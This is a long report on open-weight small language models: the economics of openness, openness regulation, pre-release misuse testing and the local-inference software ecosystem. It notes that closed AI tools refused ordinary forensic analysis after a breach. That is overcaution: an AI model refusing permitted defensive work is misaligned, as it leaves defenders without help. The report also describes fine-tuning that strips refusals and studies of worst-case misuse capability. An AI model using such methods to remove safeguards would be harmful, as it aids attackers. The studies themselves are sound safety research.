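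At k = 0.26, experience is valuable enough that the developer encourages as much of it as possible, cutting the first fee by 80% and making the model almost fully open. Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. With these numbers, Harvest is best up to a k of about 0.192, Defend from there to about 0.237, and Dominate from there to 0.267, the upper limit of the theory's range.

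In the theory, as customers become more attached to a developer's models, restriction first becomes profitable. A developer that sees this attachment growing could easily misread it as a sign that it can now safely publish more.

### How forced openness can hurt users

Suppose a government requires full openness. A developer that would have chosen Harvest changes nothing. One that would have chosen Defend has to open up while charging the same fee, which leaves society as a whole better off. But one that would have chosen Dominate switches to Harvest and charges 2.5 instead of 0.5. Full openness makes the rival so easy to adopt that the developer can't keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee to build up experience.

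At k = 0.26, the higher fee lowers first-period quality from 5.42 to 3.13. Second-period quality rises only from 13.55 to 14.06. In this theory, users' benefit in each period is half the square of the quality:

- Without the rule: 5.42² ÷ 2 + 13.55² ÷ 2 = 106.6
- With the rule: 3.13² ÷ 2 + 14.06² ÷ 2 = 103.8

Users are worse off, and so is society as a whole, since the total of users' benefits and the three companies' profits falls from 158.7 to 154.2. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

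The trap is narrow in this example because total welfare falls only when k is above about 0.257, the last 4% of the range. At k = 0.25, the developer would still choose Dominate without the rule, but the rule raises users' benefit from 95.9 to 103.8. Other numbers would give a wider or narrower trap, or none.

It can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model. The established developer then has more trouble keeping the deployer, and the low-fee strategy may never be worthwhile. The same can happen if the published material is of little use to rivals. In a version where the rival has to pay to enter the market, a rule can do good by letting in a competitor the developer would otherwise have kept out, though it can still do harm when entry is cheap.

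Nobody appears to have measured k for a real application. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers would give teams different amounts of experience with one model, then have them adapt that model and a rival's to the same standard on new tasks. If the more experienced teams were faster with both, most of their knowledge would be portable and the trap unlikely. Until someone runs such a test, the result is a reason to watch prices after an openness rule takes effect, but a weak reason to oppose the rule.

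Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, the government pays deployers 0.5 per unit of use. At some strengths of learning, this leads the developer to switch from Dominate to Defend and raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy. Smaller subsidies can help everyone when they move a developer from Defend to Harvest, before counting what the government spends.

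### Rules that reward open-source models

Governments more often reward openness than require it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator that sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for what counts as open source, and a penalty for models below it. The penalty can represent the cost of paperwork from which open models are exempt.

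A developer and a company that fine-tunes its model then bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer chooses how open to be, and the fine-tuning company decides how much to improve the model. Opening up costs the developer sales and some release work, but saves it hosting costs and improves its reputation. Meeting the threshold becomes worthwhile at roughly this penalty:

penalty = threshold × (lost sales + release costs − gain in reputation − hosting costs saved)

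Lost sales and release costs both grow with the quality of the model, so a penalty that persuades a developer to open a weak model may not persuade it to open a strong one.

If a model is weak, a rule that penalises its developer for falling below a threshold of openness can benefit both the developer and the company that fine-tunes the model. In one example, the model starts with a performance of 0.1. Without a rule, the developer keeps it almost closed, and the other company improves it only to 0.102. A moderate threshold leads to more openness, a better model and higher profits for both companies. For a model that starts at 1, a higher threshold still helps the company that fine-tunes it, but at the developer's expense. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, and nobody gains. If the threshold and penalty are both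 very high, the developer withdraws the model.

In this theory, developers tend to open weak models partly and keep strong ones closed, even without any rule. Qiu and colleagues give the example of Google, which publishes less capable models alongside its closed ones. The theory fits the releases above fairly well, and it suggests that rewarding openness would mostly lead companies to release more laptop-sized models, because they give up the least by publishing those, and would rarely change what they do with their best models.

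The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from disclosure and documentation requirements, according to Qiu and colleagues, but not if the developer monetizes them. A non-profit like Ai2 should meet that condition easily. It is less clear whether Alibaba and Thinking Machines do. Alibaba gives away Qwen3.8-27B and plans to sell a hosted version, while Thinking Machines sells access to Inkling 2 Small on Tinker and planned to give away the weights. Either company would need to know whether selling access to a model counts as monetizing the free download before relying on the exemption.

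A strict condition could discourage open releases. A company that would lose the exemption by selling a hosted version of a model it gives away might give up the sales, or it might keep them and stop publishing the model, particularly if the hosted version earns more than the exemption saves. The threshold for counting as open source also matters. Qiu and colleagues report that, under Singapore's framework, an open-source model should come with everything needed to retrain it from scratch. Olmo 3 comes close to that, but most of the commercial laptop models don't.

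### The users neither theory counts

The fee in Xu and colleagues' analysis is for using the developer's own hosted service. A deployer that runs Qwen3.8-27B on its own machines pays no fee, and one that prefers to rent can use any host that offers the model. Harvest, which combines a high fee with full openness, would be very difficult to sustain with an Apache 2.0 model because other hosts would undercut the developer.

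Kimi K3's licence makes something like Harvest more practical. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. They may charge that much because they owe Moonshot a share, or because a model of that size is expensive to run.

Qiu and colleagues account for self-hosting by assuming that the company that fine-tunes an open model pays to run it. They also assume that a fully open developer can't charge for use or support and can gain only reputation, although Alibaba, IBM and Thinking Machines all sell services around models that anyone can download.

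Neither theory includes people who run a model at home without a deployer. They gain from a free model even if they never pay anyone for tokens, and the calculation behind the openness trap leaves out that gain. The omission hardly matters for a model too large for any home computer, but the gain could be most of the benefit of a 30B model, so the trap is a poor argument against requiring developers to publish small models. Both papers also leave out the harm someone could do with the weights, which might be an argument against such a requirement.

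Local use could also affect the developer's income. An engineer who spends months with Qwen3.8-27B at home learns how Qwen models behave, and may find Qwen3.8-Max easier to adapt at work. The engineer would then have gained the kind of experience that Xu and colleagues describe from the free small model, without the developer having to cut the price of the large one. But the engineer might also find that the small model is good enough for the job and have no need for the large one.

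## Judging whether a small model's weights are safe to publish

Licences and delayed releases can protect a developer's income, but they do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm with a model, because that person will ignore the licence and can wait for the release.

A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten its filters or withdraw the model, as the British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can release a corrected version, but the old copies keep working, and nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine.

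Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports scores from 32.0% to 86.3% for seven open-weight models on a test of resistance to harmful requests. That difference matters to a company choosing a model for a public chatbot, but much less to someone prepared to remove the safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't count refusals as a durable protection for an open release.

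So the developer has to check the model before publishing the weights. It needs to know what the model can do, what a hostile user could train it to do, how much this adds to what people can already do with downloadable models, and whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the release.

### What ordinary tests can establish

Most testing for severe misuse concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task.

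The Swiss developers of Apertus hired an outside security firm, Orange Cyberdefense, to assess the model's cyber risk. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the firm found that the new version had limited use for attacks, well below that of other common open-weight models. It was also too unreliable at producing output in a fixed format for attackers to automate much with it. The developers saw no reason to block the release. The formatting weakness may not limit attackers for long, though, because ordinary users also want reliable formatting and a later version will probably have it.

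A bad score can also mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that such tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." After extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic still couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. A company can respond to that doubt with more monitoring only if it hasn't published the model's weights.

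Whether a model's weights are safe to publish also depends on who the attacker is. A model that would not help a government laboratory might still help a novice. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For a laptop model, it makes sense to test for an attacker with little money and no data centre, as well as the well-equipped one developers more often have in mind.

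### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a hostile expert could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build an equally good model from scratch.

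Wallace and colleagues first trained a version to comply with harmful requests. It refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges. OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk in biology is that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which fell below that threshold. In biology, they also made comparisons with other open-weight models.

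| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | one point better on one, worse on three | level or somewhat better |
| Four biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio | about the same on average | about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking challenges and simulated networks | no better on any | not compared |

The biology version answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version hardly improved. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker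 could make that many attempts when searching code in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was possible, and it published the weights.

The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training. It may also have understated what a real attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because the researchers used small sets of training data and simple tools. They tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and assumed that the laptop-sized gpt-oss-20b was less capable. That was a sensible way to find the worst case, but it means they didn't separately measure the model most people could run at home.

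We also can't assume the result holds for a 30B model published in December 2026, because laptop models have improved a great deal since that result. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What a release adds to models already available

Thinking Machines ran a similar study before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small in the summer of 2026. It trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that neither model, even with its refusals removed, was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

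That is encouraging, but outsiders can't easily check it because neither the company's post nor the model card gives the scores on the dangerous tasks. The test also didn't involve a laptop model, since Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters and needs at least 180 GB of memory even when compressed.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another new open-weight model, uses much the same standard. Beam gets a "Limited" cyber rating if it doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence or add a material threat relative to comparable open-weight models. According to the report, Beam is a capable assistant for familiar kinds of attack but can't carry out a difficult intrusion on its own.

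All these developers consider marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. This is reasonable because keeping a model private achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

Suppose the best published model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous ability, and a model that scored 60 would give a novice serious help. Ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher than the last. Each can truthfully report a small increase, but the tenth model scores 60. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should consider absolute risk as well. In practice, that means a developer sets a maximum score in advance and doesn't publish a model that exceeds it, whatever its rivals have done.

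An open model can add risk even if it is slightly weaker than the closed model it is compared with. OpenAI treated o3 as a rough guide to what attackers could already get by tricking a closed model, but OpenAI could still ban those attackers or improve o3's filters.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Removing a model's refusals is easy partly because the withheld knowledge is still in the model. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, small enough to run on almost any recent laptop.

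The filter first searches the training text for terms associated with dangerous biology and keeps documents with fewer than two such terms. The stricter version discards the rest, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small language model reviews flagged documents in the final stage and puts the harmless ones back. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour.

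The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models remained resistant to this training, whereas earlier protections, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text also left the filter's effect intact, though it quickly undid one of those earlier methods. This matters for laptop models because many people adapt them for harmless reasons.

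Filtering leaves a large gap, because a filtered model can still read and use dangerous information that someone gives it. Adding circuit-breaking, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the information can also read it without a model's help. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might still help someone make sense of a hundred papers.

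The hostile training took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at the same $2 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models harder than earlier researchers had tested theirs, but OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least a million dollars, and we don't know how a filtered model would hold up against that attacker. The tests also measured factual knowledge, using multiple-choice and similar questions, and not whether anyone could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

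Removing only some of the biology data from training may not be enough to limit a model's ability in biology. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training text and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut.

Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, saying that large companies could easily afford this kind of filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. A user who downloads a commercial 30B model usually can't tell whether the developer filtered its training data thoroughly. A fully open developer can let people check, but if it also publishes the discarded documents, it gives users much of the information it tried to keep out of the model.

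Filtering also forces a developer to choose one version of the model. A vaccine researcher may need the virology that the developer removed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic to avoid this problem.

GRAM gives each sensitive subject, such as virology, its own group of extra neurons in every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses all its knowledge to predict the next token, but the training mainly changes the virology neurons, and sometimes only those. Most of what the model learns about virology is therefore stored in those neurons, which the developer can delete after training. The developer could sell the complete model to vetted laboratories and publish a copy without the virology neurons, while paying for only one training run.

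Roland and colleagues used GRAM to train models with 800 million parameters on ordinary text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each of the four subjects had its own removable group of parameters, so one training run gives 16 possible versions. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as never having trained on the subject, and hostile training recovered little of the deleted knowledge. When the researchers labelled only half the training text by subject, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did, which is useful because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

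They also tested models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. But the larger models still had more knowledge of that subject than the smaller ones. A 30B model with its virology knowledge removed could be more dangerous than a small enough ordinary model.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says GRAM hasn't been used in any Claude model and the company is "not sure it ever will be." The experiments measured how well models predict text, and nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Some dangerous abilities may also be impossible to separate from useful ones. This is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for virology, because people want coding models to find and fix bugs, which requires knowledge of how the bugs work.

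### How much protection small size gives

A small model can store fewer facts, which should make it less useful for building weapons. It also tends to do worse on long tasks. UK AISI found that even GLM-5.2, which is far too large for a laptop and was the strongest open-weight model it had tested by July 2026, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was at the longer end of that range on simulated network attacks, which require planning and carrying out many steps.

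Attackers can also rent large open models very cheaply, so few would choose a small model to save money. UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' own prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The laptop described earlier takes about two hours to process a million tokens, so it would need more than eight days and about $2 of electricity. The real time would be shorter, because a model carrying out an automated attack reads far more tokens than it writes, and reading is faster.

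Privacy is a better reason for an attacker to choose a small model. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 might notice an attack and close the account, but there is no host to notice when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

Size is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) reports that, with better instructions, small local models can complete more sophisticated hacking exercises than earlier work suggested. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-27B scores higher on SWE-bench Pro than Opus 4.6, which UK AISI counted among the most cyber-capable models of February 2026. SWE-bench Pro tests fixing software, not attacking it, so the score doesn't show that Qwen3.8-27B is equally good at hacking, but it is a strong reason to test the model's hacking ability instead of assuming that 27 billion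 parameters are too few.

Criminals are already using cheap open models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The attackers combine software meant for testing a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The agency says that the weaknesses they exploit are not new and that basic security would prevent nearly all of these attacks. For now, the attacks are also easy to detect.

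This doesn't show how many attackers used laptop models, large open models or closed models bought from illegal resellers. But attacks like these depend more on speed, patience and low cost than on ingenuity. A model's small size offers less protection against a program that tries a thousand known weaknesses than against one that has to find a new one, and probably offers the most against harms that require deep scientific knowledge.

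### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

People disagree about whether publishing weights helps attackers or defenders more. The disagreement became a public argument in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider restrictions. Nvidia and other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, which had 25 signatories when Jensen Huang posted it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, but Anthropic still had not as of August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

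According to the letter, open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Developers, cloud companies and chip makers then have to compete, which lowers costs. Customers can keep their data and any improvements they make, and they aren't tied to one supplier.

On security, the signatories admit that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise responding to them. Closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few of them, one failure can affect everyone. With open weights, many more people can examine a model and develop safeguards for it. The signatories therefore ask the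 government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

Anthropic replied on July 27 in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He agrees with the letter about access and customer control, and partly about competition. He also thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

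His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights. He wants to counter that with chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. To address misuse, he wants mandatory safety testing of all "sufficiently capable models, open and closed" before release. He speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to work.

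Amodei rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives an example from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if all goes well.

Cybersecurity provides a good example in support of the letter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, after the breach of Hugging Face in July, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so GLM-5.2 did the forensic work instead, going through more than 17,000 actions. A closed provider can reduce this problem by placing fewer restrictions on trusted defenders, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. But a small organisation under attack may not have such access, and it may not want to send confidential records to another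 company. Running a model on its own machines would solve both problems.

But David Chismon, a technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Fixes also help only once organisations install them, and many are slow to do so. The balance could shift as defences improve, but weights published this year will still be available to whichever side has the advantage in the meantime.

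Amodei has the better argument on biology. Thousands of people examining a model's weights can find its flaws, but they can't speed up a vaccine trial by much, and the letter offers no biological equivalent of a software patch.

His proposal for testing is open to Krueger's objection that a model can pass every test and still be dangerous. Testing is more useful for stopping clearly dangerous releases than for certifying safe ones. Which models would need testing also depends on what counts as "sufficiently capable". Most laptop models would probably be exempt today, but because the criterion is ability and not size, a future 30B model could need testing even though it fits on the same laptop.

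### Whether safety arguments protect revenue

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump White House on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, another investor, said open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes the broader charge as regulatory capture, meaning that rules supposedly for safety would protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models.

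Anthropic sells closed models, so it has something to gain. The Next Web notes that the White House has also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to make Kimi K3. PPC Land cites an earlier Axios report in which an unnamed source said that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. The source didn't name the companies, so the report doesn't establish whether Anthropic was one of them.

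In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal. He also points out that he has held his views for years. That is weaker evidence of his motives than it sounds, because Anthropic has also been selling closed models for years.

His support for testing is better evidence, since the tests would apply to Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI, which had signed the July letter, endorsed a version without those provisions.

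Still, a rule that applies equally to everyone can hurt some developers more than others. If two independent tests a year cost $2 million, that would be 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but nearly 7% of the roughly $30 million a year that Ai2 gets from its largest grant for open models. Exempting weaker models would remove most of the larger company's advantage. The details of the exemption are therefore a good place to look for regulatory capture, and a company that wants to rebut that accusation could support a broad exemption.

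Critics have also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to switch them off worldwide. Anthropic objected that other companies' models offered the same capability, which is much like open-weight developers' argument about marginal risk. The Next Web suggests a fair reply, that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to models it could still monitor and withdraw, and never asked to publish their weights.

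The signatories have commercial interests too, including Nvidia's chip sales and Meta's plans for Muse Glimmer. Signing also required little commitment, and OpenAI defended open weights without promising to publish any more of its own. None of this makes either side's security arguments wrong.

### Why a developer might publish no small models at all

Anthropic keeps even its small Claude models closed. Amodei's post is about what governments should do and doesn't discuss whether Anthropic should publish a harmless model.

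Danger is a poor explanation for keeping Claude Haiku 4.5's weights closed. The model scores 39.5% on SWE-bench Pro and 9.7% on Humanity's Last Exam in the Inkling-Small comparison. Alibaba reports much higher scores on both for Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can already download. These benchmarks don't test dangerous skills, and the companies reporting the scores may have run them differently. But unless Haiku is unusually good at something harmful, publishing it would add little to what attackers already have.

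Revenue is a simpler explanation, since Haiku still sells for far more than similar models. Competitors could also learn from the weights how Anthropic designs its models, and might learn something about how it trains them. A developer also has to spend researchers' time on worst-case tests and on the software that makes a model easy to run. If Alibaba and Google already supply good free models, Anthropic may think another one would do too little good to justify the effort. It may also worry about risks its tests missed, or about bad publicity if someone committed a crime with a model called Claude.

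Anthropic has sometimes put safety ahead of sales. In April 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from public release because of the model's hacking ability, and must have lost some revenue as a result. That makes it easier to believe the company takes dangerous capabilities seriously, but it doesn't explain why Haiku's weights are closed.

A rival's release wouldn't help outsiders tell the motives apart, because it reduces both the danger and the lost sales from publishing a similar model. They would need cases where safety and revenue point in different directions:

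| Situation | A developer concerned only with safety | A developer concerned only with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A small model passes worst-case tests but still sells well | publishes it | keeps it closed |
| A model fails the tests but no longer earns anything | keeps it closed | has no reason to keep it closed |
| Prices of small models collapse, with no change in test results | changes nothing | becomes more willing to publish |

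Real companies care about both, so it would take a pattern over several years, rather than one case, to settle much. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published the worst-case tests and the model, which is half of the evidence in the first row. It didn't show how much revenue it expected to lose.

Small models that a developer has stopped selling would be especially informative, because the developer has almost no revenue from them left to protect. If such a model also passes worst-case tests and the developer still won't publish it, the reason is more likely to be trade secrets or the work of releasing it than safety or sales.

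Anthropic could make its motives easier to judge by running the tests on Haiku 4.5 that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and by stating beforehand what result would be good enough for release. The tests wouldn't require Anthropic to publish anything, but if Haiku passed and stayed closed, the company would have to give a reason other than danger.

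## Getting the model onto people's machines

When a developer publishes a 30B model, most people can't use the files directly. Someone has to host them, convert them to a format that laptop software can read, shrink them and build a program to run them. Outsiders do much of this work, and the developer rarely pays them for it.

### From published file to working program

Most developers upload their weights to Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than three million models. They also upload smaller files that describe the model's layers and list its tokens. Hugging Face's library, transformers, can run a model from these files, but it suits researchers better than people who just want a program on their laptop.

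Programs that run models on laptops usually need a GGUF file, which stores the weights and the information needed to interpret them. A script makes this file from the original upload, and a second program quantizes it. The download page *Qwen3-32B-GGUF* lists file sizes for one of Alibaba's older models of 65.5 GB at 16 bits, 34.8 GB at 8 bits and 19.8 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit file actually averages about 4.8 bits per weight.

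Quantizing a model means deciding which weights to store more precisely, often after running sample text through the model to find the ones that matter most. When outsiders do this, the quality of the file depends partly on their choices. On Hugging Face, users of one outside account's conversion of Qwen3.8-27B reported that its sample data did not cover the part of the model that predicts several tokens ahead, so their attempts to rebuild the smallest version failed. Alibaba leaves nearly all of this work to others. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published 54. Meta, however, published its own quantized files for Muse Glimmer.

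A runtime then loads the file, manages the memory and calculates each token. The best-known runtime is llama.cpp, which the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models on a MacBook with 4-bit weights. Meta's own code for the models was designed for Nvidia chips. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison (2026) quotes Gerganov's original notes, where Gerganov said he wrote the program in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly".

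The applications Ollama and LM Studio make all this easier. LM Studio has ordinary windows and buttons, and Ollama has its own catalogue of models that users can download by name. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) reports that both rely on llama.cpp.

People who are comfortable typing commands don't need either application. Hugging Face gives two commands for Muse Glimmer: one installs llama.cpp, and the other downloads Meta's GGUF file and starts a server with a chat page that opens in a browser. Hugging Face also wrote instructions for Glimmer to install itself as an agent. The model inspects the computer, looks for a suitable GGUF file, makes one if none exists, and checks that the new copy answers correctly. This only helps someone who already has Glimmer running somewhere else.

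| Step | Who usually does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's business customers and investors |
| Conversion and quantization | volunteers, Unsloth, sometimes the developer | whoever does the work |
| Runtime | llama.cpp's core team and outside contributors | Hugging Face, chip makers and unpaid volunteers |
| Application | Ollama, LM Studio and others | investors and buyers of paid services |
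| Inference | the user's computer | the user |

Hosting alone can be expensive. A million complete downloads of a 20 GB file use 20 million GB of traffic. At an assumed cent per GB, that would cost $200,000, and the people downloading the model don't pay for it.

Lee and colleagues describe how Hugging Face pays for this. By 2023 it reportedly had about $70 million in annual recurring revenue, mostly from closed, managed versions of its platform. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and IBM joined its $235 million funding round that year. These companies compete, but all benefit from a common source of models that none of them owns. Hugging Face later reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor would have too much influence.

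### Who writes llama.cpp

Lee and colleagues studied 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, or about seven a day. They sorted the changes by the files each one altered. They used project membership, email addresses and online profiles to work out who employed each contributor, and read company announcements and blogs for evidence of motives.

Individual contributors made roughly 65% of the accepted changes in the project's earliest quarters, but only about 30% by 2026. The combined share from company employees and the core team rose by the same amount.

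Much of the code is specific to one kind of chip. The table compares the number of changes for each kind with its share of downloads of llama.cpp's ready-made versions.

| Chip maker | Accepted changes to code for its chips | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple | about 420 | 8.7% |
| Intel | about 280 | 4.5% |
| Huawei | about 130 | 6.3% |
| AMD | fewer than 130 | 5.5% |
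| Qualcomm | fewer than 130 | 0.5% |

These counts include everyone who worked on the code for a chip, not just the chip maker's employees. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the code for Nvidia's chips. The largest contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who took part as an individual. AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads added thin translation layers so that their chips could use the same code. The 800 changes are better evidence of demand for Nvidia chips than of Nvidia's investment in llama.cpp.

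Vulkan is an open standard that works with graphics chips from many makers. Nvidia's share of changes to the code for Vulkan rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by 2026. One of Nvidia's changes supports a feature that only its own hardware has, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for every maker's chips could follow.

Companies that make models do little to get them running on people's machines. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each. The median family had no changes from its own developer, and developers made 6.7% of the changes overall. The core team made 34.4%, and people with no known affiliation made 30.2%. Only seven companies contributed any of this work: Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Liquid AI, Tencent and Google.

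Alibaba and Meta are not on that list, although Meta worked with Hugging Face on support for Glimmer a few months after the study period ended. Developers of popular models can expect someone else to add support for them, but a less popular developer may have to do it itself. IBM, for example, has an employee on the llama.cpp team who supports its Granite models.

### Whether chip makers and Hugging Face now control local AI

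Gerganov and his core team became Hugging Face employees in February 2026. In *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), the company said the team would still spend all its time maintaining llama.cpp. The code remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it.

Lee and colleagues argue that local models free people from cloud companies but shift control to chip makers and Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts the models, helped write the script that converts them, and now employs the core team of llama.cpp, the software that runs them. It also added a feature that lets llama.cpp download models directly from its site. Lee and colleagues think the company is close to becoming unavoidable.

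The MIT licence is the best reason to doubt that Hugging Face can control how people run models locally. If Hugging Face made llama.cpp worse or started charging for it, another group could copy the code and keep developing it without permission. GGUF files also work the same way whether they come from Hugging Face, a rival site or a USB stick.

But a copy would soon fall behind without people to maintain it. If maintaining it took ten programmers at $200,000 a year each, it would cost $2 million a year. AMD or Nvidia could easily afford that, but a group of volunteers probably couldn't. The right to copy the code therefore protects chip makers better than it protects individual users, which partly supports Lee and colleagues' argument.

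The contribution counts support it less well. Volunteers' share can fall even as they contribute more. If a project grows from 200 changes a quarter to 900, and the volunteers' share falls from 65% to 30%, their contributions rise from 130 to 270. One decision about what the maintainers will accept can also matter more than a hundred bug fixes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that accepted changes don't directly measure adoption, revenue or strategic importance.

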